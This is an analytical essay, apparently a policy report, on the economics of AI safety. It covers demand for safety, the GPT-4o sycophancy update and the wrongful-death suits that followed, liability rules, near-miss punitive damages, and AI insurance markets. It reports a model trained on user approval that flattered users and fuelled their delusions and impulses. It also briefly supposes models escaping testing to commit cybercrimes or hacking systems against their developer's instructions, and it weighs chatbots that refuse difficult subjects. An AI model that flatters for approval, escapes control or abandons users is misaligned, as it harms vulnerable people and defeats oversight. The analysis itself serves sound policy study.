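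We also can't infer customer demand for safety from how much safety work Anthropic does. Its founders control most shareholder votes, and its legal form allows the directors to weigh other people's interests against profit, so the company may do some safety work that its customers wouldn't pay for. That would benefit everyone else, but it would make Anthropic a poor guide to what a more ordinary company would do.

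The accounts reveal especially little about the worst risks. In a passage quoted by The National Law Review, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe might cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. Most of the victims would have no connection to the company, so what customers pay it for computer code doesn't show how much those people would pay to avoid the disaster.

### How to measure the price of safety

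A better test would vary safety and hold everything else constant. One standard method is a choice experiment, in which researchers show buyers pairs of products that differ in a few respects and ask which they would choose. For AI models these could be the share of tasks a model completes correctly, its grade from an independent safety audit and its price. The value of each offer to the buyer is then

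*V = x × accuracy + y × safety grade − z × price*

The chance that a buyer prefers offer A to offer B depends on *V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>, through the same formula that turns a reward model's scores into predicted preferences. The researchers choose the weights *x*, *y* and *z* that best fit the answers. A buyer will pay up to *y/z* for one more grade of safety.

Suppose two models are equally accurate and cost the same, and 73% of buyers choose the one with a safety grade one step higher. The higher grade is then worth one point of value. If buyers split evenly when the safer model costs $4 a month more, the higher grade is worth $4 a month to them. A developer that could earn that grade for $3 per customer would have a commercial reason to do so.

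An experiment like this gives buyers the information that Askell and colleagues expect them to lack. It could therefore show strong demand for safety that never appears in actual sales, and would be a better guide to what customers might pay if audits were common and easy to understand. People may also claim to value safety more in a survey than they do when they have to pay for it. Researchers can reduce this problem by making some of the choices real, for example by giving participants a budget and charging them for the subscription they pick. Business customers would need a separate study, because the person who chooses a model for a company is usually spending the company's money and may worry most about being blamed for an accident.

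The experiment should also separate protection for the buyer from protection for strangers. One version of the safety grade could measure how often a model gives its user harmful advice, and another how well it resists helping someone else build a weapon. Buyers get most of the benefit when they pay for the first kind of safety. Paying for the second hardly changes their own risk, because an attacker can use a different model and millions of other customers' choices matter just as much. Even buyers who care a great deal about the danger therefore have a reason to let others pay.

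## The GPT-4o lawsuits and developer liability

Customers sometimes reward a developer for making its product less safe. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users, partly because OpenAI had used their approval as a training signal. Families and several US states have since sued the company over deaths, violence and psychotic episodes that they blame on ChatGPT. OpenAI disputes the claims, and as of early December 2026 no reported ruling had decided whether it was liable for any of this harm. If the plaintiffs win, OpenAI will have to pay for harm that may not have driven away any customers.

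### Training on approval

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as an AI model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattery and agreement. Training on human feedback always carries some risk of sycophancy, because people like to hear that they are right.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April update made sycophancy worse. During training, OpenAI scores each response on several things, such as whether it is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

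A simplified version of the reward shows how this can happen:

*reward = main score + k × approval score*

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer gets a main score of 2 and an approval score of 0, while a flattering answer gets 1 and 3. If *k* is 0.2, the honest answer has the higher total, 2 compared with 1.6. If *k* is 0.5, the flattering answer has the higher total, 2.5 compared with 2, and training makes the model more likely to flatter.

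OpenAI's tests of the update before its release mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

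An average approval score is a poor way to detect harm to a small minority. According to OpenAI's 2025 data, reported in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, 0.15% of users in any week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A trial with 10,000 users would include about 15 such people. Even if the new model were dangerous for all of them, their ratings would barely change the average.

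The commercial return on flattery is less certain than it looks, because users may tire of a chatbot that praises everything. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It reversed the update within days, before any family had sued it over a death, so its reputation alone gave it some reason to act.

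Some people had grown attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and the company quickly restored the older model for paying customers. It finally removed GPT-4o from the consumer app in February 2026.

OpenAI still considers the thumbs-up data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can fail.

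### Claims by users and their families

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents' complaint is about GPT-4o's design more generally.

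More suits followed in November. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the motion to have a San Francisco court handle them together. Five of the eight cases it discussed concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The court eventually combined 12 cases, and by December 2026 there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

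Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents some of the users who survived and are suing, says that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT caused Mariah Hill and Garrett Works to develop psychosis, from which they are recovering. It also represents the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. Mathias allegedly began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from the app. If that is right, removing the model did not end the danger that the families describe.

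In the Raine case, OpenAI responded that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had tried to get around its safeguards. His parents see the same chat logs as evidence that the safeguards failed.

### Claims by people who never used ChatGPT

Some of the alleged victims were third parties. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Representatives of both estates sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions, including his belief that his mother was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge allowed the suit for Soelberg's estate to continue alongside the state-court suit for his mother's estate. The ruling was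 procedural and did not address whether ChatGPT was to blame.

The largest group of these suits concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged the account for conversations about armed violence, but had not told the police. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for contacting them.

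In November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 suits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI claims that the constitutional right to free speech protects conversations with chatbots. It also says it had no duty to warn the police because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It adds that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The judge scheduled a hearing for 17 December on OpenAI's earlier request to have the case tried in British Columbia.

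OpenAI is also defending suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 25 November 2026).

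### Claims by states

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*, the state alleges, among other things, that chief executive Sam Altman cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o and that OpenAI used only 1% to 2% of its computing power for safety after promising 20%. Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable.

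The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits on 14 October. They mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe, particularly for children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also present sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent. OpenAI describes the sycophancy as a training mistake that it corrected, so to prove manipulation the states would have to show that it was more deliberate.

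Because a false advertising claim concerns what OpenAI told the public, the states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases.

### Is a chatbot a product?

In American law, a company that sells a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it was careful. This rule generally does not cover services. The families suing OpenAI argue that ChatGPT is a product with a defective design, while OpenAI calls it a service.

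Whether a chatbot is a product also came up in a case against Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and let the case proceed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court determined that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. They differ mostly on how much weight to give a preliminary ruling. The parties settled before any court ruled on the merits, so there is no final decision to guide the OpenAI cases.

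Internet companies have traditionally relied on Section 230, a US law that protects them from liability for what their users post. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 courts had rejected this defence for chatbots. The GPT-4o plaintiffs may also benefit from a ruling that month, in which a California judge upheld a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a minor. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that the judge found substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design, regardless of the content the user had seen. Meta expects to win on appeal.

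Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot than in a video feed. An endless feed is a design feature whatever the videos contain, but a chatbot flatters people through the words it writes. The reward signal may be the strongest evidence of a design choice, because OpenAI chose it before the model wrote any particular response.

The claims about psychosis face another obstacle in some states. A federal court held in a gambling case that New York law requires a physical injury for product liability. This requirement could exclude people whose harm was purely psychological.

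### How liability changes the amount of care

Suppose a developer's chatbot could cause an accident that does $1 billion in harm, and each unit of testing costs $10 million. The first unit reduces the chance of an accident from 10% to 6%, the second to 4% and the third to 3.2%.

| Units of testing | Cost of testing, $ million | Expected harm, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
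| 1 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | 62 |

A developer that pays for none of the harm does no testing, unless its customers demand it. A developer that pays for all of it buys two units, because the third would cost $10 million and save only $8 million. This is also the best amount for everyone combined. With finer units, the developer stops where

*cost of one more unit = fall in the chance of an accident × harm*

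Different legal rules can produce this result in different ways:

| Rule | What the victim must show, besides harm and its cause | Who bears the harm that remains despite proper care |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer took less than reasonable care | The victim |
| Strict liability | Nothing about the developer's care | The developer |
| Product liability | The product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings | The developer if there was a defect, otherwise the victim |

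Under negligence, a court might decide that reasonable care means two units of testing. A developer that does two units spends $20 million on testing and owes no damages. If it did only one, it would expect to pay $10 million for testing and $60 million in damages, so it has a reason to meet the standard. Under strict liability, the developer also does two units, but it pays for the remaining $40 million of expected harm.

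The difference affects whether a developer releases the chatbot at all. If the chatbot would earn $50 million, the developer makes $30 million under negligence and loses $10 million under strict liability. Strict liability discourages products whose harm exceeds what they earn, even when their makers are careful. Courts also don't have to decide under strict liability how much testing is reasonable in a field where even experts disagree.

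Product liability is often closer to negligence than people think. National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) calls it a strict rule because the developer's intentions don't matter, but a victim claiming a defective design often has to show that a safer one was feasible, and courts then weigh the costs and benefits of that alternative. OpenAI's earlier version of GPT-4o may be such an alternative for someone harmed by the April update. Most of the plaintiffs will need a different one. Some AI developers may argue that this test doesn't fit language models, because nobody can trace a response to a specific line of code.

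### What OpenAI changed after the suits

OpenAI has added several protections since the summer of 2025, when reports of delusions and suicides were accumulating:

- safeguards for teenagers and people in distress
- parental controls, with alerts if a child discusses self-harm or suicide
- a council of outside experts to advise on its safeguards and its models' behaviour
- a system, introduced in January 2026, that estimates users' ages and restricts what likely minors can see

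The timing fits the theory that liability encourages care, but OpenAI also faced other pressures. Newspapers were covering the deaths, and parents could stop their children from using ChatGPT. In May 2025, after only bad publicity, OpenAI had already promised to test for sycophancy and to treat it as a reason to block a release. The company also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, the kind many plaintiffs describe.

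Lawsuits can also discourage some safety work. OpenAI would have a simpler defence in the Tumbler Ridge cases if its system had never flagged the shooter's account. A developer that sees this may decide to monitor less or keep fewer records. Delaney and colleagues raised a similar concern, that a developer might avoid building deceptive models because they could prove it knew of a danger. Lawyers writing for National Law Review, however, advise that a record of thorough safety testing will help a company in court. Both can be true, because records help a company that acted on its warnings and hurt one that didn't, and no company knows in advance which of its decisions will look bad later.

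### Harm larger than the company

Liability gives a judgment-proof developer much less reason to be careful. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion builds a system with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

*0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion*

If the disaster happens, the developer loses everything it owns, but no more than that. Its own expected loss is

*0.001 × $100 billion = $0.1 billion*

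Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would halve the risk, preventing $5 billion of expected harm. It would be worth buying for society, but it would save the developer only $50 million, so a developer that cared only about profit would refuse.

The chatbot suits involve much less harm than the worst AI disasters would, and a leading developer can probably pay the damages. Liability may therefore lead developers to take plenty of care over conversations with troubled teenagers but very little over the worst disasters, which might also destroy the courts or leave nobody to sue.

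### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, he wants courts to impose some of that liability earlier. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay for the actual harm and also pay punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, for the larger risk it took. Weil also argues that courts should treat training and releasing the most capable models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, and apply strict liability.

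In the example above, $9.9 billion of the expected harm is beyond what the developer can pay. The extra damages for each near miss should therefore be

*expected harm that nobody could collect / expected number of near misses*

If the developer can expect one near miss, it should pay $9.9 billion when the near miss happens. The billion-dollar safeguard then becomes a good investment, if it also makes near misses less likely. A developer that can prevent the small accidents without reducing the chance of the large one will do only that, so Weil would make the damages highest where the same precautions prevent both.

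If the chance of a near miss is only 10%, the payment rises to $99 billion, nearly everything the company owns. At 1% it would be $990 billion, which the company could not pay. The remedy works best when a danger is preceded by frequent, modest warnings, and it fails when there are none. Weil would also make insurance compulsory, so that there is more money to collect.

American law would also have to change. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them even when the conduct was neither. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the victim's actual loss would be constitutional. For a near miss that did $10 million in harm, that suggests a limit of about $90 million, less than 1% of what the formula requires. Courts have sometimes compared punitive damages with the harm that might have happened instead, which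 would allow larger awards, but nobody has tested that argument where trillions of dollars were at stake.

A jury would have to estimate how close the accident came to a catastrophe. Experts disagree enormously about such probabilities, and a tenfold error in the estimate would produce a tenfold error in the damages. Weil would have to reply that a rough figure is better than the current figure of zero.

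It is also unclear which accidents count as near misses. GPT-4o's flattery could be one, because OpenAI trained a model on approval and got behaviour it hadn't intended, and a similar failure in a far more powerful system might be disastrous. But telling people what they want to hear is very different from killing millions. A court would probably accept the connection more readily if an AI system had broken into a hospital's computers against its developer's instructions.

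### Causation, delay and over-deterrence

All these rules require the plaintiff to show that the AI system caused the harm. That is difficult with suicide, which usually has several causes. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week in April 2025, some users would have taken their own lives whatever the chatbot told them. In the shooting cases, the shooter's decision to commit a crime comes between the conversation and the harm.

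If victims often fail to prove their case, developers take too little care. Suppose victims in the earlier example win only 40% of the time. The first unit of testing still saves the developer $16 million, but the second saves only $8 million, less than it costs, so the developer stops at one unit. A court could correct this by multiplying the damages by 2.5 when a victim wins, though a developer wrongly held liable would have good reason to complain.

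Lawsuits are also slow. OpenAI released the flattering update in April 2025, and GPT-4o had left the consumer app before any court had considered whether the model was defective. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* said the families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. A company that discounts the future at 15% a year will treat $100 million of damages in five years as about $50 million today. A fast-growing developer may discount future damages more heavily, especially if it believes that a six-month delay would make it lose the lead.

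Liability can also make developers too cautious, because a developer pays for the harm its chatbot does but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose users value the chatbot in the earlier example at $90 million but pay only $50 million for it. The testing and the remaining harm cost $60 million, so releasing it makes society $30 million better off. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million by releasing the chatbot, so it keeps it off the market.

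Developers are more likely to respond by making their chatbots avoid difficult subjects. A developer that fears lawsuits could have its model end any conversation that mentions suicide. That would prevent some terrible exchanges but also abandon people who find it easier to confide in a chatbot than in a person, and those people could not sue over the help they lost.

A broad duty to warn the police has a similar drawback. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that more than 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. If OpenAI reported one in a hundred, police forces would receive over 13,000 reports a week, and people might stop confiding in the chatbot. Some reports could save lives, so a court has to weigh that benefit against the drawbacks, with little evidence about either.

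### The European Union's revised directive

The European Union has settled in legislation much of what the San Francisco court still has to decide. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, so a provider cannot avoid the directive by calling its chatbot a service. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, and it protects anyone harmed, not only customers.

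The victim must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But if the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, and the developer then has to disprove it. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so OpenAI could still argue, for example, that a harmful answer is closer to a passage in a book than to a faulty machine.

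The EU's new product liability directive stops national governments from capping a producer's total liability, which the old directive allowed. It doesn't require punitive damages for near misses, so it doesn't address the judgment-proof problem. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on fault-based liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised directive into national law, and the new rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date. A European harmed by GPT-4o in 2025 would have to sue under rules based on the original 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

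## Insurance for AI developers

Companies that fear lawsuits usually buy liability insurance, which pays the damages in exchange for a premium. An insurer can make its customers more careful by inspecting them and charging less to those that take precautions. But a company may become less careful once an insurer pays for its accidents, which economists call moral hazard. Researchers disagree about which effect would be stronger for AI developers. In 2026, many insurers were trying to avoid covering AI risks altogether.

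### How a policy changes the amount of care

The terms of the policy matter a great deal. In the earlier example of a chatbot that might cause $1 billion of harm, the first $10 million unit of testing prevents $40 million of expected harm and the second prevents $20 million. A third isn't worth its cost. The developer buys a unit only if it saves at least $10 million itself:

| Insurance | Saving from first unit, $ million | Saving from second unit, $ million | Units of testing |
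|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Full cover, premium based on revenue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but the developer pays the first $300 million | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Full cover, premium equal to expected harm | 40 | 20 | 2 |

If the premium is based on revenue, testing saves the developer no money. A deductible, the part of the loss that the developer still pays, restores some of the incentive to test. A premium equal to the expected harm restores all of it, but the insurer can set that premium only if it can see how much testing the developer does.

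*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists several other tools. An insurer can refuse to cover companies that don't follow a safety code, monitor the companies it does cover, and reject claims that result from gross negligence. It can also fund research or lobby for stricter laws.

An insurer may fund safety research that its customers would not. Suppose a $30 million project would cut the expected damages of each of five developers by $10 million. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covers all five would save $50 million in expected claims. American car insurers similarly funded an institute that rates how vehicles perform in crashes and develops safer technology.

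The insurer saves only the damages it would otherwise have to pay, so harm that no court would compensate doesn't affect its decision. This is why the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability.

### When insurance could reduce harm

Even under the best policy in the table, a developer does only as much testing as a solvent, well-informed developer would do without insurance. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout concludes that insurers can reduce harm overall only where something has already distorted the developer's choices. The size of the distortion limits how much insurers can improve those choices, and how much they achieve depends on whether their influence on the developer's behaviour outweighs moral hazard.

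Trout sorts accidents by their victims and their size, with these examples for AI:

| | Harm to customers | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A chatbot gives faulty advice | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted material |
| Rare and above $100 million | A coding agent's bug shuts down a major technology platform | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes |

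He expects insurers to add least where customers are the victims, because customers already avoid products they know are unsafe. He sees the most potential for insurance against rare, very large accidents that hurt third parties. People tend to neglect such risks, and managers who stay in a job for a few years have little reason to prevent a disaster that will probably happen after they leave. Insurers have to think further ahead. European rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to be 99.5% confident of surviving a year's foreseeable losses, which allows for one failure in 200 years.

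Trout finds several distortions among frontier developers. These developers are racing for market share, their safety research benefits rivals, and one company's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation. The developer most willing to race ahead may also be the one that most underestimates the danger.

He gives less weight to how bankruptcy limits liability. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, and that Google or Microsoft could pay that much themselves. He thought Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, might not be able to. Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, so even the largest possible policy would add little to the money available for its victims. The case for insuring a developer of that size therefore depends mostly on inspection and research.

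Small developers are more likely to be judgment-proof, meaning they lack the assets to pay for all the harm they might cause. They have no reason to buy full cover voluntarily, because the premium would make them pay in advance for the whole risk, including damages they could not otherwise pay. Trout cites research on environmental damage as evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

One proposal is a narrow law that would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders. The law would bar pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because they are not independent enough to restrain it. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, suggests that the government first endorse a voluntary mutual and require developers to buy cover only if that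 fails.

In a mutual, each developer helps pay for the others' accidents, so it has a reason to check on the others. Trout adds that no single member would control the board. But the members could agree on a standard that was comfortable for all of them, and none would have a financial reason to worry about harm above the mutual's coverage limit.

Trout discloses that he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and provides AI cover. He says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it. He was also consulting for AIUC when he wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* with two of its founders, Dattani and Kvist. Compulsory insurance could bring companies like AIUC more business, although a single mutual might take the largest customers from them.

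### What nuclear insurers did

Trout's main precedent is commercial nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and caps their liability for an accident. At first, private insurers supplied $60 million of cover for each large reactor and the government promised up to $500 million more. Congress later phased out that promise, partly out of concern that it would make operators less careful. It now requires the owners of other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance will pay.

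Two pooled insurers provide most of the private cover. American Nuclear Insurers, which several insurance companies run jointly, covers harm to third parties. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, covers the operators' own losses, such as damage to their plants. It is therefore a weaker precedent for Trout's first choice, an AI mutual that would cover harm to third parties.

Insurers inspected nuclear plants, modelled risks, issued safety ratings and supported programmes for accrediting operators. They also estimated the danger better than the government did. In the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government report estimated one in every 20,000 years. According to Trout, the insurers' figure proved roughly right. An insurer relying on the government's estimate would have charged about a fiftieth as much.

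Critical safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. Their contribution is hard to know because government inspectors were visiting the same plants and engineers were improving them. Insurers also had decades to study reactors that changed slowly, while a leading AI model may be out of date within months. Trout replies that an insurer can cheaply attack a live model to see how it fails, which nobody can do with a working reactor.

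A cap on liability would keep premiums from reflecting any harm above the cap. If an accident could do $50 billion of harm and the law capped liability at $20 billion, the premium would reflect at most 40% of the worst case. Trout still favours limited liability for AI catastrophes, combined with strict liability, so that insurers could focus on the danger itself instead of guessing what a court would decide.

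### The lessons of cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, who studies insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity, draw a less encouraging lesson from insurance against hacking. Insurers have sold it for more than two decades, but *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) argues that they have done little to reduce the risk.

The insurers began with very little information, because companies did not have to report most attacks and preferred to keep them quiet. Their information also went out of date as attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020 the insurers were surprised by a wave of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

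The insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and an insurer that asked for a proper inspection risked losing the customer to a less demanding rival. Premiums therefore depended mainly on a company's revenue and industry. In the chatbot example, the developer does no testing under a policy priced this way.

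Even with better inspections, insurers would not have known exactly which safeguards to ask for, because they often lacked good evidence about which ones worked. This was partly because some of the lawyers they provided after an attack did not want investigators to record what had gone wrong, in case someone used the record to sue the customer. This protected the customer from liability but made the next attack harder to prevent.

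Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI. They make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to learn from. Agents and chatbots fail in more varied ways, often out of sight, and a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. An insurer can't spread that risk by signing up more customers if they all use the same model.

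Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they agree on requiring certain protections, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with helping to make that protection standard. But insurers only had to spread a known technique, and nobody has an equally simple fix for a model that pursues the wrong goal.

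He also argues that crude premiums are better than none, because a premium that rises with the number of people who use a model gives the developer some reason to release it more cautiously, even if the insurer can't tell how safe the model is. That is true, but such a premium discourages safe and dangerous uses equally and gives the developer no reason to spend more on safety.

Both sides want developers to disclose more about incidents and safeguards, and Trout accepts that insurers sometimes get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety. On the evidence so far, insurers seem able to spread good practices once someone has identified them, but it is much less clear that they can work out what those practices should be for frontier AI.

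### The market in 2026

Few older insurance policies mention AI. If a chatbot defames someone, the general liability policy of the business that runs it may cover the claim simply because the policy doesn't exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of the AI risk that insurance covers, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

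Insurers have begun to remove coverage for generative AI from general liability policies. Verisk, which writes standard forms used by many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only that last category. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from policies that cover a company's products and finished work. Verisk's definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

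Some insurers have gone further. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion in several specialist policies. National Law Review says this exclusion may apply to any claim involving the use, development or failure of AI.

Insurers filed generative-AI exclusions quickly. Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, searched state records up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 of them in 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025 (Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The records are kept by state, so an insurer that files the same form in 40 states may be counted 40 times. AIG says it adopts the standard forms automatically, which gives it the option of using them, but it may not have done so. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the rollout as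 limited so far, while a specialist quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) expected wider use soon.

A business that loses silent cover can buy a policy written for AI, but these policies are small and have gaps. Munich Re will insure errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Some policies cover only a named model doing a named job, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which arguably include every large language model. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds a mix of explicit cover, silent cover and exclusions. AI agents may widen the gaps. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that agents' abilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability, which makes them harder to insure.

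The leading developers need far more cover than anyone sells. By October 2025 OpenAI had reportedly obtained about $300 million of cover for AI risks, and was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself (The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*). Anthropic settled a single copyright case for $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's cover, and insurance did not pay for all of it, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale does not exist.

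According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophe could exceed the whole insurance industry's capacity, that the industry might lack the expertise to insure one, and that Anthropic might be unable to insure some AI-related liabilities at a reasonable price or at all. Trout's estimate that all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital supports the warning about capacity, since the $10 trillion disaster in the earlier example would cost about nine times as much.

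### Does the retreat make safety pay?

When an insurer withdraws, the developer has to pay for its own accidents, which should make safety more valuable to it. In the chatbot example, a developer that lost a policy priced by revenue would go from no testing to two units. Much of the cover now disappearing was probably like that policy, because insurers that never mentioned AI in their contracts are unlikely to have inspected it or charged less for safer models. Developers therefore lose little expertise when these insurers withdraw.

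The gain is smaller if the developer is overconfident. Suppose it believes that each probability of an accident is a third of its true value. The first unit of testing then seems to save about $13 million and the second less than $7 million, so the developer stops after one. An insurer with a more accurate estimate would have set its premium accordingly, making the second unit worthwhile. Trout thinks a young industry needs this kind of help, which a developer loses by insuring itself.

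Most of the new exclusions affect businesses that use AI. A large customer without cover may insist on a safer model or ask the developer to pay for any damage. Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Such promises give a developer a strong private reason to prevent accidents. A small building contractor lacks a large customer's bargaining power and may not notice the exclusion until it makes a claim.

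Excluding AI losses from general policies may also create demand for insurers that inspect AI systems. A business whose general policy covers AI losses without mentioning them has little reason to buy a specialist AI policy, and insurers often test a system in simulation before selling such a policy. Cyber insurance developed in much the same way, with a separate market forming after general policies excluded cyber losses. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the AI exclusions and says they will cause more uncertainty and disputes. It plans to send clients elsewhere if an insurer imposes them, which could slow their spread.

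Insurers' retreat does little, however, to make preventing a catastrophe more profitable, because there was hardly any cover to withdraw. Existing policies already exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and limit the payout for any single claim. Victims and governments would also bear most of the loss, not developers.

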